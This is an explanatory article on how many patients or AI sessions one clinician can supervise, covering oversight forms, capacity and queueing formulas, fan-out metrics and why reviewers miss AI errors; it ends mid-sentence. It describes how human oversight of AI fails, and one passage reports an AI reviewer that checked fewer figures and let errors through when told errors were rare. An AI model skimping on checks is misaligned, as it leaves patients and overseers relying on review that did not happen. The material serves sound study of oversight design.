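# How many patients or sessions one clinician can supervise when AI delivers the care

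## What a supervision ratio counts

A supervision ratio is the number of patients, sessions, reviews or hospital beds that one licensed professional oversees over a stated period. Health services have long used such ratios for human staff, and the spread of AI has reopened the question of where to set them. AI systems now take medical histories, renew prescriptions, coach therapy clients between appointments and track signals from bedside monitors, while a doctor, nurse or therapist approves the work or stands by. This supervising clinician is the licensed professional accountable for the care that an AI system delivers or drafts.

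Suppose an AI system asks a patient with a persistent cough about the cough, fever, smoking and medicines, then writes up the case with a probable diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later reads the file, corrects it, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient directly. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of this kind with actors as patients. Saying that one doctor can supervise forty such cases could mean forty approvals in a day, forty chats open at once or forty patients over a year. It also leaves open whether the doctor reads every file or only those the software flags.

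### Four forms of supervision

Live monitoring means watching a session or a signal as it happens, with the power to step in. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used it at a Boston primary care practice, where 100 patients described their complaint to AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each whole chat over a shared screen and could interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused marked distress, if clinical harm was possible, or if the patient asked to stop. The physicians stopped none of the chats but made remarks to three patients, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. One physician per chat is a sensible precaution in an early study with real patients,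 but it occupies a doctor for as long as the patient types, and the supervisors noted that older patients often typed slowly.

Under sign-off before release, a clinician approves each AI output before it reaches the patient or the pharmacy. Utah began a pilot of this kind in early 2026 with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that in the first phase, a physician reviews every refill decision before it goes to the pharmacy. The physician need not be present during the chat and can work through a queue. Since nothing goes out until the clinician acts, overload first causes either delays or approvals too quick for a careful review.

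In retrospective review, a clinician checks the AI's output after it has taken effect. Physicians would review refill decisions this way in Utah's second phase. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes this next step as a move to fully automated refills, which is fair from the patient's side because no human would check the request before the patient got the pills. The later the review, the less it can prevent. Alan Health has a physician rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, according to Brodeur and colleagues. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes training clinics for human therapists where supervisors review cases at weekly meetings, so a client's disclosure of suicidal thoughts may wait 72 hours for a senior clinician.

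With escalation, the AI system or a second system checking it decides which cases to send to a clinician, and the rest proceed without one. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, runs its AI coach this way. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate language model that reads each client message alongside the coach. If that model finds signs of serious danger, the system pauses the chat, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. The therapist's workload therefore depends on where the company sets the threshold. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company recalibrated it. Such a change can alter how often each therapist is interrupted even if the number of clients stays the same. Missed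 escalations are harder to detect than unnecessary ones because the therapist gets no alert to review.

Most services mix these forms. Doctronic's chatbot passes harder requests to a doctor, while other doctors sign off the routine ones. Grow Therapy uses selective review, in which clinicians see only the cases that alerts flag or that are sampled for retrospective review. PHTI, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, instead classifies systems by their autonomy. In its scheme for blood pressure treatment, a "semi-autonomous" system recommends a change of dose and a clinician must approve it. Under "supervised autonomy", the system tells the patient to change the dose, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. PHTI's report of its November 2025 workshop also says that human review "is not scalable for each autonomous action", such as each message from a chatbot.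 That judgement came from a meeting that included technology developers and investors, and the report gives no ratio to go with it. Still, moving from approval to thresholds is what lets each clinician supervise more patients, because clinicians no longer see most cases.

### Four units that do not convert

Panel size is the number of patients for whom one clinician is responsible over a long period, such as a year. Costa's *Scaling MSK care safely with AI* uses this unit. It summarizes a study by the digital physical therapy company Sword Health of whether AI help lets one therapist carry more patients. Panel size depends on which clinicians are counted. The Boston practice that hosted the AMIE study has about 40,000 patients, 56 attending physicians, 110 residents and 15 nurse practitioners. That is roughly 710 patients per attending physician, or 220 per clinician of any kind, and neither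 figure adjusts for part-time work.

Concurrent encounters are AI sessions running at the same time under one clinician. In the AMIE study, each clinician supervised one session at a time. Reviews per hour is the number of AI outputs a clinician checks or approves in an hour, before or after release. Monitored beds are the hospital beds whose signals one person watches at the same time. They resemble concurrent encounters, except that the signal from a bedside monitor continues all night rather than ending as a chat does.

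Suppose that a clinician has a panel of 2,000, that each patient has three AI sessions a year of 20 minutes each, and that all of them fall within the clinician's 2,000 working hours. (The inputs are invented, to keep the sums easy.) Patients then start 6,000 sessions a year, or three an hour. The average number of sessions open at once is the rate of arrival multiplied by the length of a session:

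3 sessions per hour × ⅓ hour = 1 session open on average

The clinician has an average of one session open at a time, but the number varies. If patients start sessions independently and at a steady rate, the clinician has no session open about 37% of the time and three or more open about 8% of the time. Signing off on every session would take three reviews an hour, whereas checking a 10% sample would take about one review every three hours. No beds are monitored at any point.

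If sessions lengthen to 40 minutes, perhaps because a new version of the software asks more questions, the panel stays at 2,000 and the clinician still has three reviews an hour to sign off, though each transcript is longer. But the average number of open sessions doubles to two, and the share of time with three or more open rises from 8% to 32%. This greatly changes the job of a clinician who monitors sessions live. A company that reports its panel size and a regulator concerned about simultaneous sessions can therefore both be correct while discussing different measures.

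A large count of AI sessions does not give a supervision ratio. Scult and colleagues report 352,649 coaching conversations over about ten months, in a network of more than 25,000 clinicians. The average of about 14 conversations per clinician does not measure supervision workload, because many of those clinicians have no client who uses the coach, and the treating therapists mainly receive alerts. Psychologists and social workers read a subset of conversations to check quality, but the paper does not report how many reviewers there are or how many conversations they read. Readers therefore cannot use it to calculate reviews per hour, which would show the reviewers' workload.

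### What makes oversight meaningful

Oversight can be worthless even when the supervision ratio is low, so the ratio needs to be read alongside a standard for effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only under four conditions: the power to change what happens ("causal power"), enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), control over one's own attention and actions ("self-control"), and the intention to do the job ("fitting intentions"). For a supervising clinician, these translate into time to review the care, the information needed to judge it, competence in the field and authority to change the outcome. A fifth requirement, which is not on their list, is a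 measured detection rate above zero.

A higher ratio most directly reduces the time a clinician has for each case. Sterz and colleagues treat attention as part of self-control, and give the example of a person who finds overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull that their mind drifts. Sometimes clinicians do not read the record at all. In the AMIE study, the clinicians who were to see the patients (a separate group from the live supervisors) should have received each transcript and summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported no chance to review either. Research staff had to store the transcripts securely and email them, which took time. These clinicians still examined the patients themselves, so they had a second chance to catch errors that a doctor would not have if signing off were the only check.

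The supervising doctor needs more information than the AI system's summary of the case, because a doctor who sees only the summary cannot notice a symptom it leaves out. The doctor must also be competent in the kind of care being delivered, and knowledge of the software does not replace that. Utah's programme separates the two kinds of expertise. AP reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot, while physicians review the refills.

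An overseer can appear to have authority but lack it in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that others in the workplace routinely ignore. A reviewer who checks refills afterwards and can mark one as wrong, but cannot reach the patient or the pharmacy, would be in much the same position.

The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewing clinician notices and corrects. It differs from the number of interventions. Supervisors stopped none of 100 AMIE chats, which puts the underlying rate of stops below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This result does not show what share of the chats that needed stopping a supervisor would have caught, because zero stops could reflect either an excellent chatbot or an inattentive supervisor. Measuring the detection rate requires a count of the errors present, either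 from a second, independent reading or from deliberately planted errors. Testing does not routinely include such counts. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations of medical AI leave out the human labour of catching its errors, although its interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers suggest that AI agents in healthcare still work under near-total human oversight.

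Three known human weaknesses lower the detection rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay vigilant beyond 30 minutes. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a more accurate AI system can make its reviewer worse at spotting the errors that remain.

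### Whether anyone has set a number

Searches have found no numerical supervision ratio for AI-delivered care from any regulator or professional body, though one may exist.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on human oversight. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and halt them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 sets a minimum headcount only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't limit how many decisions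 one person may oversee, and neither article mentions a measured detection rate.

In the United States, Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's overview, finds that states are willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, if licensed humans remain accountable. That condition doesn't set how many patients or sessions one clinician can supervise. Utah's first phase sets a figure of 100% of refill decisions, but this is a share of cases, so a doctor could meet it while approving ten refills a day or a thousand. The World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' organisations, adopted a statement in October 2025 that calls for human oversight and a clear means of overriding AI recommendations. News Ghana's account of it, *Global Doctors' Group Sets Ethical Boundaries for Medical AI*, mentions no ratio.

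Numbers are easier to find for supervising people, since some US states cap how many physician assistants or nurse practitioners one doctor may supervise. Guidance on human caseloads can be looser. The AIMS Center's *Caseload Size Guidance for Behavioral Health Care Managers* (2025) gives clinics questions and two worked examples for choosing a caseload. A legislature may yet set a figure for AI. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* (2026) reports that at least 47 US states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI in May 2026.

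## How review time and interruptions limit the number

Even without a rule on supervision ratios, the length of the working day limits how many patients one clinician can supervise. The limit depends on how often patients use the AI system, how many of those encounters the clinician reviews and how long each review takes. A clinician who stays under the limit has time for the reviews, but the supervision may still be unsafe.

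### The capacity formula

For a clinician who signs off on AI encounters, the largest possible panel size N is

N = (H × U) / (a × r × t)

The numerator is the time available for supervision each day, which is the clinician's working minutes (H) multiplied by the share of them that can go to supervision (U). The denominator is the review time one patient generates on an average working day. This is the number of AI encounters per patient per working day (a), multiplied by the share of encounters the clinician reviews (r) and the minutes per review (t).

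Suppose a doctor works 360 minutes a day and can spend 70% of them, or 252 minutes, on supervision. Each patient has 0.02 AI encounters per working day, or about five a year, and the doctor reviews every one for six minutes. (These inputs are illustrative, and a real clinic would need to time its own reviews.) Each patient then takes up 0.12 minutes of the doctor's day on average:

252 / 0.12 = 2,100 patients

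The doctor does 42 reviews a day. If those reviews cover only one encounter in ten, the ceiling rises to 21,000 patients, and the other 378 encounters each day go ahead without review.

The formula does not count the errors that the doctor catches. Suppose that 2% of encounters contain a serious error and that the doctor detects half of the errors in the cases they read. Under full review, the 42 daily encounters contain 0.84 errors on average, and the doctor misses 0.42 of them. If the doctor reads a random tenth of 420 daily encounters, there are 8.4 errors on average and about 8 go uncorrected. A tenfold increase in the panel therefore produces a nineteenfold increase in uncorrected errors. Software that picks out the risky cases could do better than a random sample, but the figure of 21,000 would be the same either way.

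Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, builds a theory of AI oversight on the same constraint, that the number of outputs multiplied by the time per review cannot exceed the reviewers' available time. When there are too many outputs, some go unread or each gets less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the theory because a hospital controls its own caseload. That exemption applies less well to a chatbot that patients can open at any hour, since the caseload can rise without anyone booking an appointment. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years in Naito's model.

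The share reviewed, r, also depends on how well the AI system performs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two AI systems on non-medical tasks, where their accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With the other inputs above, those shares give ceilings of about 5,400 and 7,100 patients per clinician. A clinic therefore can't use another clinic's patient-to-clinician ratio without checking that both use the same system, and perhaps the same version.

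### How long a case waits

The formula treats reviews as if they arrived evenly through the day. In practice several patients may finish their chats within a few minutes of each other, and then nobody does for half an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply standard queueing theory to people who check AI drafts. For a single reviewer, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × t

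Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's available time that the work takes up, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the simplest textbook queue, c² is 1 and the average time from a case's arrival to its finished review is t / (1 − ρ). The table applies this formula to the six-minute reviews above. Its last column assumes two clinicians sharing one queue and twice as many patients.

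| Utilisation | Patients per clinician | Minutes to a finished review, one clinician | Minutes to a finished review, two clinicians sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 12 | 8 |
| 70% | 2,100 | 20 | 12 |
| 90% | 2,700 | 60 | 32 |
| 95% | 2,850 | 120 | 62 |

Keeping the doctor busy 90% of the time instead of 70% adds 600 patients and triples the time to a finished review. At 90%, the doctor has six spare minutes an hour to work off a backlog, enough for one extra review. At 100%, waits keep growing for as long as the clinic stays open. The last column shows that waits can be quite different at the same ratio of patients to clinicians, depending on whether clinicians work alone or in a pool.

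These figures assume that the rest of the doctor's time is free. A doctor who spends 70% of the day on supervision and fills the other 30% with appointments they can't interrupt has no free time, but U is still 0.7, the same as for a doctor who keeps the 30% free.

An hour's delay is usually harmless for a routine refill, but it could be dangerous for a patient who has described chest pain to a chatbot. Suppose a clinic wants 95% of reviews to begin within 15 minutes, with one doctor taking cases in order of arrival. In the simplest queueing model, that doctor can be busy only about 30% of the time, which reduces the panel from 2,100 patients to about 900.

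Moving urgent cases to the front of the queue shortens their wait with much less idle time for the doctor than relying on spare capacity. If urgent cases are rare and go first, they wait an average of about five minutes even at 90% utilisation, because the doctor only has to finish the current case. This works only for cases the software flags as urgent. A patient whose symptoms the AI system has misread waits with everyone else, and only spare capacity shortens that wait.

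*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, considers human oversight too slow if the expected wait for a person exceeds the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. It requires the system to refuse an action when no operator can review it in time, and it requires designers to set the escalation threshold and staffing together. Refusal by default is easier to defend for a new opioid prescription than for an insulin renewal, where doing nothing can also hurt the patient. A medical version would therefore need a separate default for each kind of decision.

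Missed errors lengthen the queue when they come back as complaints, corrections or extra appointments. Bartolucci and Vivo include this rework in the time each task takes. In another illustrative example, a doctor receives seven cases an hour and spends exactly six minutes on each, so the average wait for a review to start is seven minutes. If 5% of cases return and need another 40 minutes each, the average time per case rises to eight minutes, utilisation rises from 70% to 93%, and the average wait rises to about two hours. The panel that fits into 252 minutes falls from 2,100 to 1,575.

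In Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model, each extra minute spent on one draft in a long queue delays everyone behind it. A reviewer who wants to keep total delay and errors down should therefore let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and spend less time on the risky ones too. The model has no clinical data behind it. If clinicians behave as it predicts, the detection rate falls as the panel grows, and a clinic that measured the rate during a quiet pilot would overestimate the rate at full load.

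### When two sessions need the clinician at once

Live monitoring has a tighter limit, because a session in trouble can't sit in a queue for an hour. Suppose that a clinician watches over n sessions, that each needs the clinician a fraction q of the time, and that the sessions are independent. While the clinician is dealing with one session, the chance that at least one other also needs attention at that moment is

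1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1)

If ten sessions each need the clinician 2% of the time, the clinician is busy only about a fifth of the time. But at any given moment while the clinician is helping one patient, there is about a 17% chance that another is waiting. The chance that a second session needs help at some point during the intervention is higher, roughly 30%, because new problems can start before the first one ends. With twenty sessions, the 17% rises to 32%. These figures assume that problems occur independently, which isn't true of problems that share a cause. For example, a faulty software update could make every session need the clinician in the same minute.

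Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they asked how many robots one person could control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the answer "fan-out". A robot can run unattended for a certain time before its performance drops below an acceptable level (the neglect time, NT), and it then takes the operator some time to put it right (the interaction effort, IE). The number of robots that one person can handle is

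fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

An AI session that needs one minute of attention in every 50 has a neglect time of 49 minutes and a fan-out of 50. One minute in 50 is the same 2% as before, and fan-out is 1/q. But a fan-out of 50 assumes that no two sessions need the clinician at the same time. With 50 sessions, the chance that at least one other session needs the clinician at any given moment of an intervention is 63%.

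Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. They also pointed out that a designer could lengthen the neglect time by making the robot slower. Similarly, if a chatbot took twice as long over the same interview, a clinician could have more sessions open at once without getting through any more patients in a day.

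Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues observed in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the basic formula also leaves out false alarms. If three out of four alerts are false and each takes as long to check as a real one, the clinician needs four minutes in every 50 instead of one, and fan-out drops from 50 to 12 or 13.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for waiting. They added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for the operator (WT) to the time that the operator spends on it (IT):

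fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the example where each session needs one minute of attention in every 50, an average wait of one minute cuts the fan-out, the number of sessions one clinician can supervise, from 50 to about 25. A wait of three minutes cuts it to 13.

The waits were measured while 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated military aircraft through two half-hour missions. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including the measured waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others.

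Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones, far more than aircraft queuing behind one another. One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. The percentages don't carry over to medicine, because only three people used each version and none were clinicians. But the finding about noticing matters for live monitoring, because the formula counts only the time spent fixing a problem and assumes the problem is noticed at once. The physicians in the AMIE study stepped in during only three of 100 chats, which would suggest a very large fan-out, but they were able to step in because each was watching a single chat from start to finish.

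In a newer test with similar results, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can manage. The paper attributes this to people acting on their own estimates of how long a robot can manage alone. The less accurate the estimate, the further the number they handle falls below what the robot's abilities would allow. A clinician who doesn't trust an AI system checks on it too early, and each unnecessary check takes time that could have gone to another session.

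Researchers in this field often treat 70% utilisation as a limit on people as well as on queues. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That is a reasonable basis for setting U at 0.7, but the threshold comes from the supervision of machines, and clinicians who read transcripts may tire at a lower or higher utilisation. The threshold is also a poor guide to how many sessions a clinician can supervise at once. If each session needs the clinician 2% of the time, 35 sessions bring utilisation to 70%, and whenever the clinician is intervening in one session, there is an even chance that another needs them too.

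### Trying the formula on measured workloads

Implantable heart monitors offer a rare set of real numbers. These small devices sit under the skin for long periods and transmit a short recording whenever they detect an abnormal rhythm, often wrongly. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, timed nine trained reviewers at five hospitals and found that they got through 105 recordings per hour, or one every 34 seconds. The 368 patients in the study's main data set produced an average of 0.40 recordings a day each. One hundred patients therefore take

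100 × 0.40 / 105 = 0.38 hours, or 23 minutes, a day

At that rate, 252 minutes of review a day would cover about 1,100 patients. Reviewers' speed ranged from 27 recordings an hour at the slowest hospital to 150 at the fastest, so the maximum ranges from about 280 patients to nearly 1,600. Physicians did the reviewing at the two slowest hospitals. Between them, the two physicians read 95 recordings in three hours, a pace that would limit each to about 330 patients. Three hours is too short a test to show that physicians in general are slower, but a rule that only a physician may sign off could lower the maximum by far more than any change to the software.

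The number of recordings also varies with the reason for monitoring. Patients monitored because of fainting produced 0.58 recordings a day, and those monitored after an unexplained stroke produced 0.22. At the average reading speed, one reviewer could cover about 760 patients in the first group or 2,000 in the second. Monitors record seven days a week, so a reviewer who works five days has to handle 0.56 recordings per patient per working day, which lowers the estimate of 1,100 patients to about 790.

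The study mainly tested an algorithm, partly based on AI, that discards recordings it judges to be false detections. It removed 42.8% of them and cut the daily work for 100 patients from 23 minutes to 13, enough to raise the ceiling to about 1,900 patients. However, the algorithm would also have discarded an estimated 2.6% of true arrhythmias. The researchers found 15 such recordings in their test sample, each from a different patient. In 12 of those patients, the algorithm accepted another recording of the same arrhythmia earlier or within three days. Two patients had no further recording of that arrhythmia for the algorithm to assess, so a reviewer who relied on the filter might never have seen it.

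The 23 minutes probably underestimates the whole job, because it leaves out the time needed to contact patients. It also rests on 29 sessions totalling less than 19 hours. Several authors work at hospitals, but at least one works for Biotronik, which makes the monitors. An earlier study by Seiler and colleagues put the review time at 6.7 hours per patient per year in Europe and 8.4 in the United States, five to six times the 83 minutes implied by the newer timings. Bisignani and colleagues argue that the older figures are much too high for the system they studied, but accept that the two methods aren't directly comparable. Because the estimates differ so much for such a narrow task, a clinic should probably time its own staff before it settles on a ratio.

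Primary care is a harder test because AI takes over only some of the work. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (Porter, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a US doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give 2,500 adults all the care that guidelines recommend: 14.1 for preventive care, 7.2 for chronic disease, 2.2 for acute problems, and 3.2 for documentation and messages. The estimate adds up the time for every recommended service, using 1,000 hypothetical panels built from national survey data. *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* (Yarnall, Østbye and colleagues, 2009) had earlier estimated 21.7 hours. Doctors do have panels of this size, so many must be leaving out recommended care, shortening it or working late.

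Porter and colleagues calculated the 2.2 hours a day of acute care from 637 visits per 1,000 adults a year, at 21 minutes each, for 2,500 patients. If an AI system handled all of these visits and the doctor reviewed each one for six minutes, the doctor would spend 38 minutes a day on them instead of 132. With the same inputs, the capacity formula gives a ceiling of almost 17,000 patients, but only for a doctor who does nothing else. For a doctor who also provides the rest of the care, the AI system would cut about an hour and a half from a daily workload of 26.7 hours. The visit rate might also rise, because patients may well consult a free chatbot about complaints that they wouldn't have taken to a doctor. The worked example at the start of this section used five AI encounters per patient a year, eight times the rate of these acute visits.

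Teams save far more time in the same study. If dieticians, counsellors, nurses and medical assistants took over everything their licences allow, the doctor's day would shrink to 9.3 hours for 2,500 patients, or 7.4 hours for 2,000. Much of the saving comes from 10.8 hours a day of counselling, on subjects such as diet and weight, which is also work that AI coaches now attempt. The study allots the doctor no time for tasks that others take over completely, such as screening for depression, because those colleagues are responsible for their own work. An AI system has no licence. If it took over the same 17.4 hours of work and the doctor's checks took a tenth as long as the work itself, the doctor's day would go back up from 9.3 hours to 11. (The savings for chronic and acute care are themselves assumptions, since the researchers found little data on them.)

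### Staffing before a rollout

Some hospitals say they do this calculation in advance. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports on an April 2026 panel of hospital technology leaders. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that Stanford uses its framework for assessing AI to consider, for example, how many more cardiologists it would need if it launched a tool that reads heart ultrasounds. He gave no figures, so it is unclear what review time Stanford assumes or whether a calculation has ever stopped a launch.

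The question at Stanford includes the time it takes to act on an output as well as t, the time it takes to check it. Naito separates judging an output from responding to it, such as by revising a treatment plan, and argues that more accurate AI doesn't reduce the work of responding. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist at Penn Medicine, made a similar point on the panel. When a tool spots possible heart disease on a scan, the patient needs an ultrasound and then an appointment, and there may already be a wait for both. He also doubted that human review could be the main safeguard, partly because people are bad at watching algorithms and there are "not enough humans".

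Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia developed an AI tool to go back through a year of MRI scans and flag possible neurological conditions, so that the hospital could call those patients in. The tool flagged more cases than the team is big enough to handle, according to Luis Taveras, the hospital's chief digital and information officer.

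## Why reviewing clinicians miss AI errors

A clinician with enough time for every review will still miss some of the AI system's errors. Out of 1,000 reviewed cases, the number of errors that get through is

missed per 1,000 = 1,000 × e × (1 − d)

Here e is the AI system's error rate and d is the clinician's detection rate. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two interact.

| AI error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | Errors per 1,000 cases | Caught | Missed |
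|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1% | 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |

If the AI system makes a fifth as many errors and the clinician still catches 80% of them, missed errors fall from 10 to 2. If the clinician catches only 30%, 7 are missed and most of the improvement is lost. In the last row, the AI system makes fewer than half as many errors as in the first row, but more errors reach patients.

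The clinician also catches fewer errors per hour of review. At six minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 100 hours. The clinician catches one error every two and a half hours in the first row and one every 33 hours in the third.

These are rates per 1,000 cases, and a higher supervision ratio usually means more cases. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. Similarly, if a clinic tripled each clinician's caseload because its new AI system made half as many errors per case, each clinician would miss 50% more errors, even if they still caught the same share.

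### The incentive to check less

A rational reviewer would spend less time checking a more accurate AI system. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save, on average, less than a minute of later work. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later.

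With those inputs, the ideal reviewer of an AI system with a 5% error rate spends about nine minutes on each case and catches 83% of the errors. At a 1% error rate, the ideal reviewer spends less than a minute on each case and catches 15%. The reviewer misses about 8.5 errors per 1,000 cases at either error rate. A more accurate AI system saves the reviewer time, but it only reduces missed errors once its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

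The result depends heavily on how much harm a missed error is assumed to do. In medicine a missed error can kill a patient, and that harm is hard to express in minutes. If a missed error counted as 6,000 lost minutes instead of 600, fewer than one per 1,000 would get through, but the ideal review of the system with a 1% error rate would take 12 minutes. A clinic that takes missed errors this seriously therefore can't use the better AI system to shorten reviews to a minute each.

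Lijo's model also predicts that people who overestimate an AI system's accuracy will work faster and miss more errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they gave a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment involved no people, but they have the same incentive to check less when they think errors are rare. Naito cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI system becomes more accurate.

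### Long periods of watching

People also miss things that they are trying hard to find. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how, in 1943, the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock pointer for two hours as it jumped forward about once a second, and press a button whenever it made an occasional double jump. Their performance dropped by some 10% to 15% after half an hour.

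*Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of vigilance research, shows similar declines in vigilance from three laboratories, with about 30 signals an hour. People also became slower to respond over 40 to 50 minutes of watching.

Of the four forms of supervision, live monitoring is the most like Mackworth's test. A clinician watching a chat has to notice a dangerous reply before the patient acts on it, and such replies are probably much rarer than 30 an hour. Sign-off before release is quite different, because the transcript stays on the screen and the doctor can reread it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast between medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on, and the signals in vigilance experiments, which soon disappear.

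A chart is also harder to check than Mackworth's clock, because recognising an error in it takes medical knowledge. Mackworth's volunteers knew exactly what a double jump looked like, while a doctor reading an AI system's case summary may be looking for a wrong dose, a diagnosis that doesn't fit or a question the system never asked. We can learn little from laboratory tests of vigilance about how well doctors recognise such errors.

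### Rare errors

People miss rare targets even when the targets stay in view. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

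Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening workload of 14 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single sitting, where half the mammograms showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during ordinary screening.

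The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But if that affected their motivation, it should have made them more careful in the clinic, where they believed patients were waiting for a result.

Reviewing clinicians miss errors partly because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the tumour in more than a third of the cancers they missed. People who rarely find anything also become less willing to flag an ambiguous case. A doctor who has approved 200 correct refills in a row might skip the kidney test results on the next one, or read them and decide that a borderline dose is probably fine.

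The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, but this effect alone probably can't cancel out the benefit of a much better AI system. In the mammogram study, the miss rate rose two and a half times when cancers became 50 times rarer. At those rates, reviewers would miss 60 cancers per 1,000 mammograms when half the images show cancer and 3 when 1% do. Between the first and third rows of the table above, the miss rate rises from 20% to 70%, although errors become only five times rarer. The mammogram study and the baggage check would suggest a much smaller rise.

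### Deferring to the AI system

Automation bias could account for more of the loss. Unlike a radiologist screening mammograms, who starts from the image, a clinician signing off on AI work starts from the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI code auditors that also reviews research on people, distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they overlook a problem that the software didn't flag.

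*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In that experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Wrong suggestions had the following effect on the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly:

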